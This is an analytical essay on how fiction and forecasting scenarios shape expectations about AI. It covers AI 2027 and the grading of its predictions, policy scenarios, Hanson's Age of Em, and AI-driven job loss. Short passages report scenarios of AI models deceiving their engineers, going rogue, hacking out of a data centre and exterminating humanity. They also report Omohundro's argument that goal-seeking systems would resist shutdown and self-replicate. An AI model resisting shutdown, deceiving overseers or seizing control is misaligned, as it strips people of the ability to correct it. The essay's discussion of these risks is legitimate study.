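Heffernan's strongest claim is that reading AI stories literally does harm. She argues that investors inspired by fiction about sentient robots and downloaded brains have put billions of dollars into AI and life extension, while governments and companies have resisted or put off action on climate change. She also thinks that fear of rogue machines is a psychological displacement, in which people who can't face the damage the AI industry does to society and the environment unconsciously worry about autonomous machines instead.

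She doesn't show that the money would have gone to trains and heat pumps if investors had understood the stories better. Many of them probably just expected a profit. The claim about displacement is even harder to test, because it concerns motives that people don't know they have. Even if it were true, it wouldn't settle whether the machines are dangerous, since people can fear a real threat for a bad reason.

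### The stories that experts miss

If popular stories are mostly about people, they will leave out a lot about the technology. Researchers in a project called AI Policy Futures tried to find out what was missing. Its organisers complained in Arizona State University's *Center for Science and the Imagination and Open Technology Institute launch* (2018) that people kept recycling hopes and fears from "I, Robot" and "The Terminator". For the study that followed, *What can science fiction tell us about the future of artificial intelligence policy?* (2023), Hudson, Finn and Wylie interviewed technologists, science fiction writers and other experts, held a workshop, and led an analysis of almost 100 recent works of science fiction. They then commissioned six new stories on the themes of intelligence and justice, each with a response essay, for a series in the online magazine Slate.

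Hudson and colleagues worried about the gap between familiar figures such as the killer robot and what AI and automation would realistically mean for policy and society in the near future. They found that people struggle to say where a machine intelligence begins and ends, and how far it acts on its own, which makes such systems hard to govern. Films usually remove this difficulty. Ava in *Ex Machina* has one body and apparently one will, so when she leaves the house, the audience doesn't wonder which company, user or program was responsible.

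For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 academics in the summer of 2020, in fields including computing, literature, education and AI ethics. They asked which stories about AI dominate, how far these differ from reality, who tells them and which stories are missing. The interviewees thought the dominant stories were too extreme. In the positive ones, AI solves everything or works like magic. In the negative ones, it takes over the world or threatens individual people's safety and livelihoods. Their most common example was "The Terminator", followed by HAL. One scientist said that films mostly tell either the story of Pinocchio or the story of an uprising, and that both are "much more about people than they are about AI".

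Over half the interviewees wanted more stories about AI helping people make art and music. They also suggested science, teaching, care for the elderly, community life and the environment. Many wanted stories about unfairness, such as face recognition that leads the police to stop people from groups they already stop too often. Some suggestions were very ordinary, such as postal sorting, supply chains, heating and watering the lawn. One interviewee admitted a lot of these would be "boring stories", which is probably why few people have told them. Bostrom's advice to give more credence to boring possibilities would apply to most of this list.

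Chubb and colleagues recorded what experts believed about stories but, as they acknowledged, didn't count the stories themselves, so some of the gaps in what stories cover may be smaller than the experts thought. For example, the experts wanted more about public policy and a universal basic income, which is close to the subject of "Player Piano". Their sense of what is realistic is also dated. Almost all of them thought superintelligence belonged in fiction, and one called the idea that AI could substitute for people "absolute nonsense". AI has improved so much since 2020 that stories about lost jobs now look more realistic.

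The study also shows that interpretations can differ widely. Chubb and colleagues cited "Ex Machina" as an example of films over-sexualising female androids, while Hermann called the same film feminist. Both could be right, because a film can condemn men who design a woman for their own pleasure and still present her to the audience for the same purpose. But if experts disagree about what the android, Ava, stands for, most viewers are unlikely to recognise the intended metaphor.

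### Audiences that take the machine seriously

The main objection to the metaphor view is that people learn about AI from these stories whatever the writers intended. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed 60 students in Budapest who weren't studying science or technology, half before ChatGPT appeared and half after. They asked the students to imagine a very bad future and a very good one, however unlikely, and asked separately what they expected. Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction without being prompted. Only eight thought it hadn't influenced them, and seven of those eight mentioned it anyway. One student said "Terminator" had influenced him though he had never seen it.

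Few of these students took the films as straightforward predictions. Two considered science fiction highly realistic, and six considered it entirely unrealistic. Most thought it contained some truth, greatly exaggerated, and typically put its worst futures 100 to 200 years away. So these viewers treated the stories as forecasts they needed to tone down. If the robots really stand for an underclass, that isn't much better than believing the stories. Vicsek and Pinter also warn that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because they sound like the plot of a film. The second group relied less on films, since many had used chatbots themselves, though some thought the chatbots made the films more believable.

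People who build AI have taken ideas from fiction too. *Echoes of myth and magic in the language of Artificial Intelligence* quotes Minsky as saying that he never stopped thinking about how minds might work after he read an Asimov robot story in 1942. In a more literal case, Socher partly credited "Her" for his investment in Replika. Even academic writers on fiction treat stories as forecasts. *From human to posthuman bias*, a paper about discrimination in speculative fiction, lists novels beside the technologies they supposedly anticipated, and presents "2001" as a forerunner of many recent incidents in which AI went rogue.

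Hermann and Heffernan wouldn't deny any of this, since it is what they complain about. But it means that a story can mislead people about AI even if its author meant it as a metaphor. Viewers who are glad when Ava escapes in *Ex Machina* have accepted that there is someone inside the machine to free, and some will conclude that any machine that is intelligent enough would want its freedom. The film could be wrong about what machines would want even if it is right about men and women. Samantha in *Her* may represent the comfort that a lonely man looks for after a divorce, but that doesn't make the film's economy any more believable.

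A metaphor can also depend on a true claim. Čapek's attack on factory owners depends on a claim about what employers do when they find cheaper labour, and economists can check that claim without deciding what the robots stand for.

### Whether research on superintelligence is fiction too

In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), Dejan Grba, an artist and researcher in Belgrade, accepts that fictional AI can provide metaphors for thought experiments, but says it can't provide valid foresight because it is drama written for popular consumption. Researchers who warn about superintelligence often say that their arguments have nothing to do with films. Grba disagrees, arguing that much academic work on the dangers of AI uses the same material as fiction and makes it look scientific.

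He is especially critical of Bostrom's book "Superintelligence" (2014). He writes that Bostrom describes how a superintelligent program might take over the world but takes it as obvious that such a program is possible, without explaining how it would come about. He also sees no reason why software built to pursue a fixed goal would invent the idea of domination and make that its ultimate purpose. In many such speculations, he says, "superintelligence" could be replaced with "magic" without changing the meaning. He suspects that big AI companies talk about extinction because it helps them argue that only they should have a licence to build the most advanced systems.

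Some of this is unfair. Bostrom's book has a chapter on possible routes to superintelligence, though a reader may well find them unconvincing. Defenders also argue that a machine could seek domination without having it as its ultimate purpose. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that even a robot built to play chess would resist being switched off, copy itself onto other machines and try to acquire resources, unless its designers took special precautions. Unlike the Terminator, which was made to kill, the robot would do these things because they help it win at chess, and nobody would have to program them in.

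Campaigners against AI risk regard *The Terminator* as a nuisance. Hilden reports in *How new science fiction could help us improve AI* that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on dangers from new technology, found that the Terminator kept turning up in articles about its early work. The institute's complaint suggests that it doesn't rely on the film to make its case.

Grba accepts part of the argument. He calls it plausible that engineers could irreversibly hand critical tasks to powerful systems they can't adequately control, which is one of Russell's main worries. He faults Russell mostly for assuming that all people share the same interests and for overlooking the flawed and harmful systems that institutions already use. Neither complaint has much to do with science fiction. Grba challenges the defenders better when he demands evidence that software would behave as they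 say. Omohundro's claim is about how systems with goals behave, so researchers can test it on real systems.

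## Stories written to be realistic

Some forecasters agree that films are poor guides to the future but think a story can be a good guide if its writers aim for accuracy and let critics correct them. They usually call such a story a scenario, a detailed account of a possible future that readers can judge on its plausibility.

AI Impacts, a small think tank that studies the future of AI, described one way to write realistic stories about AI in its *AI Vignettes Project* (2021). A writer drafts a short history of the future, asks for comments on whatever seems unrealistic, and revises the draft, repeating the process until the complaints subside. AI Impacts mainly wanted to find out whether abstract ideas about AI, especially claims that it might wipe people out and proposals for keeping it safe, could be turned into believable events. If nobody can write a plausible story in which a safety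 plan works, that is some reason to doubt the plan, though the writers may just lack imagination.

The method depends heavily on who comments, because people who share the writer's assumptions will run out of objections sooner than outsiders would. AI Impacts also admitted that it had no systematic way of choosing which futures to write about, so revision can make each story more realistic and still leave the collection skewed toward some kinds of futures.

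AI Impacts also keeps a list, *Fiction relevant to AI futurism*, of its own vignettes and mainstream films and novels. Readers can filter it by theme or by type of scenario, such as a very fast rise in AI capability. Each work has a rating for how strongly AI Impacts recommends it to people thinking about the future of AI. The rating combines realism, ease of reading and how well the work conveys some useful intuition, so a high score doesn't mean that a story is realistic. AI Impacts calls the rating "very rough and probably not consistent".

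Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at AI Impacts, recalled one of its workshops in *forecasts vs. fiction*, an interview on jasmi.news. Some participants wrote about a day in the life of a character in 2035 who talks to her AI husband. Kokotajlo wrote a dated timeline that began in the present. He later expanded it into a blog post, "What 2026 Looks Like", published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He predicted AI models that reason in writing before they answer, sweeping controls on exports of AI chips, and training runs costing $100 million. He also got many things wrong. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, that someone who missed the date might take the post for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years.

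This success is encouraging, but it is only one case, and people remember it because it went well. Kokotajlo said that dozens of people could have written something as accurate, but most of them were busy building AI or trying to make it safe.

### Writing *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI, left in 2024 over what he saw as its recklessness, and founded the AI Futures Project to write a sequel. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how a fictional American company called OpenBrain might build superintelligence. Kokotajlo and Alexander wrote it with Eli Lifland, who has an outstanding record in forecasting competitions; Thomas Larsen, a former AI safety researcher; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student.

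The writers started with quantities they could extrapolate. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, and GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵. OpenBrain's first important model, Agent-1, takes 4 × 10²⁷, or 200 times as many as GPT-4. The writers then worked out what someone would do with such a model. OpenBrain uses Agent-1 to speed up its own research, which produces a better model, which speeds up the research further. The resulting very fast rise in capability is called an intelligence explosion. By late 2027, according to a New York Times column reprinted as The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), Agent-4 is making a year's worth of research breakthroughs every week and threatening to go rogue. By then, Chinese spies have stolen American AI secrets, and OpenBrain's engineers have caught their models deceiving them.

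The team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and did it again. When they couldn't tell what would happen next, they ran war games in which people played the companies and governments. In one game, the players asked their AIs to design working lie detectors, which let American and Chinese leaders test each other every day to check that nobody was breaking a treaty. The president also used them to test his own people's loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo said nobody on the team had been thinking about lie detectors until then. Hanson complained that "Her" left out this sort of consequence.

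More than 100 people commented on the drafts, and the team held about 25 of these exercises. Alexander then rewrote the text to make it more entertaining. The final version has two endings, one in which the race to build better AI continues and one in which people slow it down. In the first, the AI exterminates humanity by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres, as the Croatian news site tportal reported in *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*.

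Kokotajlo trusts this kind of story more than a Hollywood film because he was trying to predict what would happen. He said most fiction is "dangerous to learn from" because its writers want to entertain people or prove a point, so they aren't trying to represent reality correctly. But trying to predict the future isn't enough, since Kubrick also meant HAL partly as a forecast and was decades too early. The better reasons to trust *AI 2027* are the comments from its many reviewers and the work that went into it, which Kokotajlo put at more than half a year for five people.

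He agreed that the probability of everything in the story happening was "extremely small", as it must be for any story with so many details. Some details were little more than guesses. For example, the team asked people in Washington who would win the 2028 election, and nobody knew. They had Vice President Vance win because they had to pick someone.

The date in the title has caused more confusion, because some readers took the story as the team's average expectation when it was faster than that. In a note added in November 2025, the team explained that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year for human-level AI and that their medians were later. A forecaster could give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still expect to wait until after 2030, because the remaining probability is spread over decades. In a comment on a critical post, *My AI Predictions for 2027*, one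 team member said that the scenario had been at roughly the 80th percentile of how fast they expected things to go, meaning about an 80% chance that progress would be slower.

### How the predictions turned out

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts for the previous year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It estimated how fast each quantity had moved compared with the story, and put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of real progress covered roughly what the story fits into eight months. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

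| Prediction | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The team was most clearly wrong about the coding test. The best score was 72% when they made the prediction. They expected it to rise by 13 percentage points, but it rose by 2.5.

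The team graded its own predictions, and the overall figure depends on several judgements. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, but nearly half of them concern computing power, so the team averaged by category instead. This gave a lower figure, and choosing the less flattering method counts in their favour. They also had to grade AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Progress was at 104% of the pace in one of their model's forecasts, but only 66% of the pace on the graph they had published, which contained an error. They marked themselves down on how much AI was speeding up software research, mainly because they now thought they had overestimated the speed-up at the start.

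The predictions for 2025 were also easier to make than those for later years. The team admitted that its description of how companies train AI to follow a written set of principles was already true when the story came out. *AI 2027* became famous for its account of superintelligence and human extinction, and correctly predicting OpenAI's revenue is little evidence for that account. A reader commented on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned, meaning that it has the aims its developers intended, until something goes badly wrong.

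The team's forecasts have changed a lot since publication. In January 2026, tportal relayed a Guardian report that the team now thought fully autonomous coding would probably arrive in the early 2030s, with superintelligence around 2034. Three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported faster progress than the team had expected. Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI good enough that a company with it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again.

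The biggest change came on 10 November 2026. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had in the past, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that if METR was right, the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the story. All of them now expected an AI in 2027 that could replace a company's entire staff of human researchers, unless people deliberately slowed progress. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

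Others disagree about how much this vindicates the scenario. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the chance of such a researcher arriving in 2027 was not far below 50%. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than *AI 2027* projected, and that the gap is growing. METR's estimate and Naam's data could both be right, since METR's estimate is about the pace of research at Anthropic and Naam's data are mostly about the length of tasks at OpenAI and Google.

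The forecast moved from the early 2030s to 2027 within a year, so the exact months in the story should be given little weight. The team does deserve some credit for publishing each change along with the reasons for it.

### What critics say about the story

Ali Farhadi, who ran the Allen Institute for AI when the scenario came out, told The New York Times that it didn't seem to be grounded in scientific evidence or in how AI was developing. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a persistent critic of the AI industry, called it a work of fiction. He complained on his blog of "thin" logic behind one of its central claims, that superhuman AI would have a bigger impact than the Industrial Revolution. One of the team replied in the comments that they had argued for their timeline at length in research papers published alongside the story. Unlike viewers of "Terminator 2",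 readers of the scenario can look up those papers and find the step they reject.

Publishing research also lets others find its mistakes. According to jasmi.news, a LessWrong user called titotal argued that errors in the team's model had given people a dangerous illusion of certainty. Readers could become too certain even if the errors are small, because months, charts and decimal points make a story look more precise.

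Some critics say that telling a single story with the authority of expert forecasters makes doom seem inevitable and hides how much people could still do about it. The second ending partly answers this objection. Kokotajlo wanted many more branches, and his team ran a competition for alternative scenarios, but it drew only about 15 entries, most of them poor. In one entry, life goes on as normal until a superintelligence suddenly hacks its way out of a data centre and takes over, roughly as Skynet does. Kokotajlo marked it down as implausibly abrupt.

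Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, doubted the scenario's pace. According to tportal, he said that AI would need many more practical skills to cope with the complexity of the real world, and that society's enormous inertia slows radical change. The New York Times columnist worried that dramatic storytelling would crowd out boring outcomes, such as AI that mostly behaves well. Bostrom calls this good-story bias, and having forecasters write the plot doesn't remove it, since Alexander's job was to make the scenario gripping.

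The most useful criticism is a rival forecast, because readers can later see which was closer. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a programmer predicted that AI would not substantially speed up software projects by the end of that year, and rejected the story's claim that by July 2027 people would be making video games of 2025 quality in a month. METR's estimate already makes the first prediction look doubtful, at least inside AI companies.

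### Several futures and their assumptions

Writers who don't want to commit to one future can describe several. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, wrote *The future of AI* for policymakers, with five scenarios that each have two possible endings. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI-driven research leads to fast progress or progress levels off, and in whether one developer dominates or many compete.

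CFG started with 25 factors that could affect policy and cut them to nine that were reasonably independent of one another. It defined each as something that either happens or doesn't. "Automated AI R&D", for example, means that AI agents can make the whole process of AI research at least three times as fast. Nine factors allow 2⁹, or 512, combinations. The team threw out those it thought inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, then grouped the rest by similarity and asked outside experts what it had missed.

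CFG also explained many of its choices. It dropped futures in which the United States and China escalate an AI arms race before AI can automate research, because it thought governments wouldn't care enough. A reader who expects them to race anyway can put those futures back. CFG left job loss off its list of core factors because job loss depends largely on how autonomous AI becomes.

Each scenario also lists its assumptions. In "Plateau", AI companies run out of good training data, agents keep failing at long tasks, businesses adopt AI slowly and investors lose interest. Progress levels off by late 2026. In reality, METR estimated at that time that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, so the scenario now looks unlikely, at least on its original schedule.

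CFG wouldn't count this as a failed forecast, because it says its scenarios are "not predictive". It chose them partly for their usefulness to policymakers. It left out futures in which powerful AI models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale, and said this was "not because it is unlikely". That choice is sensible when planning for emergencies, but the five scenarios don't show how likely a good outcome is, and a reader who treated them as a representative sample of possible futures would worry too much.

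### One technology and standard social science

Hanson's "The Age of Em" (2016) is less of a story than either of these, since it has no plot or characters. Hanson assumes one new technology, brain emulation, and asks what standard economics and other social sciences imply about a world full of emulated people, or "ems". Because they are software, ems are easy to copy and can run much faster than human brains. He concludes that competition would drive ems' wages to near subsistence, that most ems would live in a few very large cities, and that ordinary humans would stop working and live off their investments.

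Hanson's boldest claim is that the economy would double in size every month, which would make it about 4,000 times as large after a year. One of his arguments starts from 3D printers that could print about half of their own parts in three days. A printer could reproduce itself in about a week if the other half took as long, or in about five weeks if it took ten times as long. Hanson also noted that the economy grew much faster after people took up farming, and faster again after they industrialised. Another jump of similar size would give a doubling time of between a week and a month.

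Bryan Caplan, an economist and a colleague of Hanson's, accepted brain emulation for the sake of argument, but wrote in a review on Econlib that "the reasoning simply isn't very rigorous." He thought hundreds of bottlenecks, from natural resources to zoning rules, would prevent such rapid growth. He also argued that employers would copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who never complain, so Hanson was wrong to expect ems to behave much like people today. And he doubted that humans would have a safe retirement. If each generation of ems had just a 0.5% chance of seizing human wealth, he estimated, the chance in a single human year would be around 40%. That is roughly the chance over 100 generations, and Caplan understood Hanson to mean that the ems would experience thousands of years in that time.

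Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias. He said people could have used the same argument about bottlenecks to rule out the growth that followed farming or industry, and that his book is about what happens once people have overcome the obstacles. On motivation, he argued that the best guide to ems is the few hundred most productive people alive, who are not especially docile. He had never claimed that humans would be safe, only that there was a reasonable hope of it. His answer on docility is fairly convincing for creative work. His answer on growth is weaker, since earlier jumps in growth show that the economy can speed up but not that it can double in a month.

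Caplan and Hanson then tried to measure how much of the book was wrong. Caplan had said at least 90% of its details would be wrong if employers chose robot-like ems, and Hanson challenged him to check five random pages. In *Hanson's Predictions*, on Bet On It, Caplan used a random number generator to pick them from the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology. He went through 23 quotations and lowered his estimate to 80%. Hanson redid the count in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*. He set aside four quotations that he thought Caplan had misread or couldn't judge, or that depended on the meaning of a word. By his count, Caplan disagreed with 12 of the other 19, or 63%. Half of those disagreements came from the assumption that ems would be robot-like, and without it the figure fell to about 31%.

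This was a good way to find out what they really disagreed about, but it couldn't show who was right. Hanson's standard was the consensus of academic research, and he pointed out that Caplan had cited none. But that research is about humans, and there are no ems to study. "The Age of Em" also depends on a technology that may never arrive, so its predictions may never be tested.

### What a film would have to add

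Viewers can't easily challenge the assumptions behind "Her" the way Caplan challenged those in Hanson's book, because the film leaves them unstated. If the story had been written for the Vignettes Project, an early reader would probably have asked why Theodore still has a job, and the writer would have had to address that in the next draft.

Dates help too, but only if someone later checks them. The makers of "Terminator 2" had no reason to check theirs. Kokotajlo suggests that two people who disagree about AI each write a dated scenario, even just a page long, and look for where the two diverge, so that they know what to watch for and when. They may agree about the next three years, after which one expects an intelligence explosion and the other expects gradual economic change.

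A scenario writer can give up some of these advantages. The AI Futures Project's next big scenario, *AI 2040*, is partly a recommendation. According to a column in Kommersant, it has countries agree to pause training of the most powerful models, open their research to inspection and share control of computing power. If no government tries this, the team could reasonably say that its plan was never tested.

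## Jobs and the economy: could human-level AI leave working life unchanged?

Stories about AI show at least three kinds of economy. The characters in "Her" keep their jobs. In "A.I." and "Player Piano", machines take over the work gradually. In a fictional memo that an investment research firm published in February 2026, AI causes mass layoffs and a stock market crash within two years.

Few film-makers have shown much interest in work. Jerry Määttä, a Swedish scholar of science fiction, gave a commercial reason in *A Conversation on AI, Science Fiction, and Work* (Määttä, Bodén and Godhe, 2021). Films and television series have to earn back large investments, so their makers tell a narrow range of stories, and the labour market is "not a particularly hot topic". Novelists don't depend on investments of that size and can take more risks. Michael Godhe wondered whether film-makers turn the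 worry about losing a job into a more dramatic story in which robots exterminate workers instead of outcompeting them.

### The price of a letter

"Her" is unusual because its hero, Theodore, writes letters for a living, a job that software could obviously do. In *The beautiful, uncanny future of "Her"*, the journalist McCarty Carino noted that the film's characters seem to make good money from creative work. She thought Theodore's job suggested a "persistent premium on human skills", which would be surprising in a world of highly capable bots.

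A rough calculation shows how large that premium would have to be. Suppose Theodore earns $30 an hour and spends half an hour on a letter, so his labour costs $15. A letter of about 500 words is roughly 700 tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies charge for text. At $20 per million tokens of output, the machine's letter costs about 1.4 cents. These figures are illustrative, since the film gives no wages and AI prices differ widely between models. A model that reasons at length before it writes will produce many more tokens than the letter contains, but even if it produced 100 times as many, the letter would cost $1.40.

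Theodore could keep his job if customers cared enough about having a person write their letters to pay about 1,000 times the price of the machine's version. People do pay large premiums for handmade goods, but Theodore dictates his letters to a computer, which prints them in imitation handwriting, and he signs them with the customer's name. The recipient may not know that he exists, so the demand for human work would have to come from the customer. Customers who are happy to send a stranger's words as their own may not care much whether a person wrote them.

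Theodore could also keep his job if the machine's letters needed human help, though Samantha shows no sign of needing any. If a person had to spend two minutes checking each letter, that would cost a dollar at Theodore's wage, so the service could cut its prices sharply. But one checker would get through as many letters as 15 writers do now, so customers would have to order 15 times as many to keep all the writers in work.

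His employer has a worse problem, because customers can buy an operating system like Samantha for themselves. It can read their email and learn more about their marriages than Theodore ever will. It would also write their letters at no extra charge, so they would have no reason to use the service.

A delay in replacing human writers could save Theodore's job for a while. A law could require human authors, or the company that makes the operating systems could charge $15 for every letter, although a competitor would soon undercut it. Any of these would make his job more believable, and a line or two of dialogue could have established one.

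### Why labour that anyone can copy is different

AI can lower someone's wage by replacing their labour, as a substitute, or raise it by making their labour more valuable, as a complement. The same machine can do both. Cash machines replaced bank tellers at counting out money, but they also made branches cheaper to run. Banks opened more branches, and the number of tellers rose for about 20 years.

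When AI is a close substitute for a worker, its cost sets an upper limit on wages. Suppose a person takes *h* hours to do a task, and an AI can do it equally well for *c* in computing costs. An employer who cares only about cost will pay the person at most *c*/*h* an hour. For Theodore's letters, the limit is $0.014 divided by half an hour, or just under 3 cents an hour.

An employer can run another copy of a program whenever it has spare computers. Competition between sellers pushes the price of the program's labour down towards the cost of computing, and people who sell the same labour have to accept the same price. A brilliant human letter-writer who moved to Los Angeles wouldn't have this effect, because employers would compete for her limited hours and her wage would go up.

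However, computing might not stay cheap, because its price depends on what else its owners could do with it. If a set of computers could earn $100 an hour designing drugs, nobody would use it for an hour of work that a person will do for $30, even if the computers would do that work better. This is a serious reason to think people could still earn a decent wage alongside machines that are better than they are at everything. The argument is strongest for tasks that need a lot of computing, and weaker for tasks like writing letters, which need little.

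In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), Robin Hanson modelled how computers could go from complementing human workers to replacing them. He added computers that can do people's jobs to a standard model of economic growth, with some jobs suiting computers better than others. At first, computers are expensive and employers use them only where they have the greatest advantage. People do everything else, and because the jobs depend on one another, cheaper computers make human work more valuable and wages rise. As computers get cheaper still, they take over more jobs. Eventually the effect of replacing workers can outweigh the effect of complementing them, and wages can then fall as fast as computer prices. Meanwhile, the economy grows at least ten times as fast as before, because firms can add machine workers as quickly as they can build them.

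The model depends heavily on the assumption that machines can eventually do nearly every job. If some essential work still needed people, that work would limit how much the economy could produce, and the people who did it could charge a lot. In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo distinguished bottleneck work, which the economy can't keep growing without, from supplementary work, which isn't essential to growth. He argued that if AI can do all valuable work given enough computing, the economy will eventually automate all the bottleneck work. It may leave some supplementary work to people because the computing power is more useful elsewhere.

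In Restrepo's model, wages end up matching the value of the computing needed to do a person's work. The supply of computing grows faster than the number of workers, so the share of national income that goes to workers approaches zero. Workers could still earn as much as they do now, or more, because the economy would be so much larger. But they would have far less bargaining power, because a strike would hardly reduce output.

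Wages could also hold up if people want some work done by a human, because a machine can't satisfy that preference however capable it becomes. People still watch human chess players, although programs have long been able to beat them. If people insist on human nurses, priests and musicians, they may spend more on them as they get richer. But people who had lost other jobs would look for work in the same few fields, which would push pay back down. A few letter writers like Theodore could probably keep their jobs in a world of human-level AI, but it is much harder to believe that all his friends could too, with no change to anyone's pay or working day.

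### Gradual displacement

"Player Piano" gets much of this mechanism right. Its machinists are competing with recordings of themselves, which a factory can play back any number of times. Vonnegut also saw that the people who build such machines can lose their jobs to them. The engineer Bud Calhoun invents a device that does his job better than he does, and he is fired along with everyone else in his job category.

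The order in which jobs disappear in the novel looks less accurate now. Vonnegut's machines take skilled manual work first and leave a class of managers and engineers in charge. The AI systems of 2026 were much better at writing and programming than at physical work, so office workers had more reason to worry than plumbers. The novel also stops at partial automation. Human-level AI could do the managers' work too, and Vonnegut gives no reason why the machines' progress should stop before that point.

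Vonnegut was more realistic about money. The government in his novel gives displaced workers a decent living, so they can keep buying what the factories make, and the economy doesn't collapse. A country that productive could afford this if it taxed the owners of the machines, but its voters and politicians would have to choose to.

Hanson praised the economics of "A.I.", but Spielberg never shows what the displaced workers live on. He does show their anger, in the crowds that pay to watch people destroy old robots. In the Swedish television series "Real Humans", a political party campaigns against humanlike robots out of similar anger. Määttä and colleagues discussed the series as a story about immigration and the fear that others will take people's jobs, but the party is also a plausible response to the machines themselves. Voters who feared for their jobs would probably organise, but nobody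 in "Her" does.

### A crash set in 2028

The fictional memo shows a much faster change. Citrini (2026), an American firm that sells investment research, developed the idea with an investor called Alap Shah. The memo is dated 30 June 2028 and written as a history of the previous two years, much as "AI 2027" used a fictional history to describe a different kind of disaster. The preface, which appears in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, calls the memo "a scenario, not a prediction".

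The trouble starts in the software industry. By 2026, coding agents are good enough for companies to build rough versions of programs they have been renting. One customer threatens to do this and gets a 30% discount. Software firms respond by cutting staff and spending the savings on AI. ServiceNow charges its customers for each user, so it also loses revenue when a customer lays off 15% of its workforce and cancels 15% of its licences.

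In 2027, people start using AI agents to shop for them. The agents compare every price, cancel unused subscriptions and avoid card fees of 2% to 3%, so businesses that profited from people's impatience or loyalty lose their margins. Developers can launch a rival to the food delivery company DoorDash in a few weeks, and dozens do.

Meanwhile, laid-off office workers look for whatever work they can get. A product manager who earned $180,000 a year drives for Uber and earns $45,000. Workers like her push down the pay of people who were already driving. They also spend less, which matters because the top 10% of earners account for more than half of consumer spending. Companies that sell to them lose revenue, cut more staff and buy more AI. Citrini described this as a feedback loop with "no natural brake". In its scenario, the economy is in recession by the second quarter of 2027.

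Debt then turns the recession into a financial crisis. Investment funds have lent heavily to software companies, assuming that customers would keep renewing their subscriptions. When borrowers such as Zendesk default, the losses reach life insurers, which have invested ordinary people's savings in these loans. The stock market crashes in November 2027. By June 2028, house prices have fallen 11% in San Francisco, and lenders are wondering whether the whole $13 trillion mortgage market is sound, since even borrowers with excellent credit may not get their old salaries back. Unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500 index of large American companies is 38% below its October 2026 peak.

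### Did a story move the market?

Citrini published the memo on Sunday, 22 February 2026. The next day, the Dow Jones index fell 822 points, or 1.7%, and the S&P 500 fell 1.0%, according to CBA Newsroom's *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact* (2026). *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) reported that IBM's stock fell 13% and that the stocks of three software firms each fell more than 9%.

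The memo wasn't the only reason shares fell. On the Saturday, President Trump had announced that he would raise his newest tariffs from 10% to 15%. On the Monday, Anthropic published a post saying its coding tool could help modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that mostly runs on IBM's computers. Digital Today mentioned this post alongside the memo and a warning about the AI rally from the writer Nassim Taleb. For some time, investors had also been selling shares in companies they thought AI might hurt. Fortune's *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (2026) reported that on 12 February, ten days before the memo appeared, the S&P 500 fell 1.6% and the software company AppLovin fell 19.7%, even though AppLovin had announced better profits than analysts expected.

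The shares that fell are the best evidence that the memo had some effect. DoorDash, whose business the memo describes falling apart, lost more than 6% on the Monday, and a food delivery company isn't an obvious victim of tariffs. American Express, which also suffers in the memo, fell too. The economist Paul Krugman thought the memo may have contributed to the fall in the Dow, though he wrote in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* that the memo contained opinion but no news. He compared the reaction to the panic over Orson Welles's 1938 radio version of "The War of the Worlds", when Americans were already anxious about the economy and the threat of war.

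None of this makes the memo more likely to come true. Many investors may have learned from it that a crash could start with software subscriptions. They may also have judged the crash more likely just because the memo described it in detail, as Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters did with a break in diplomatic relations.

### Where the wages go

The memo's critics mostly attacked its economics, and one of the memo's own examples shows why. A company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. Its workers have lost $30 million a year, but $15 million of that now goes to AI suppliers, who pay for chips, electricity and buildings, and the other $15 million goes into profits or lower prices. Citrini followed the workers' lost income closely but said much less about the people who gained it.

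Krugman accepted that workers and investors hurt by AI would spend less. But he argued that if AI makes some things cheaper, everyone else has more money to spend on other things, so there is no reason to expect total spending to fall. He couldn't think of a case where technological disruption of one industry had caused a general crisis. Streaming wiped out video rental stores without causing a recession, and the technology boom of the 1990s caused one only when it ended.

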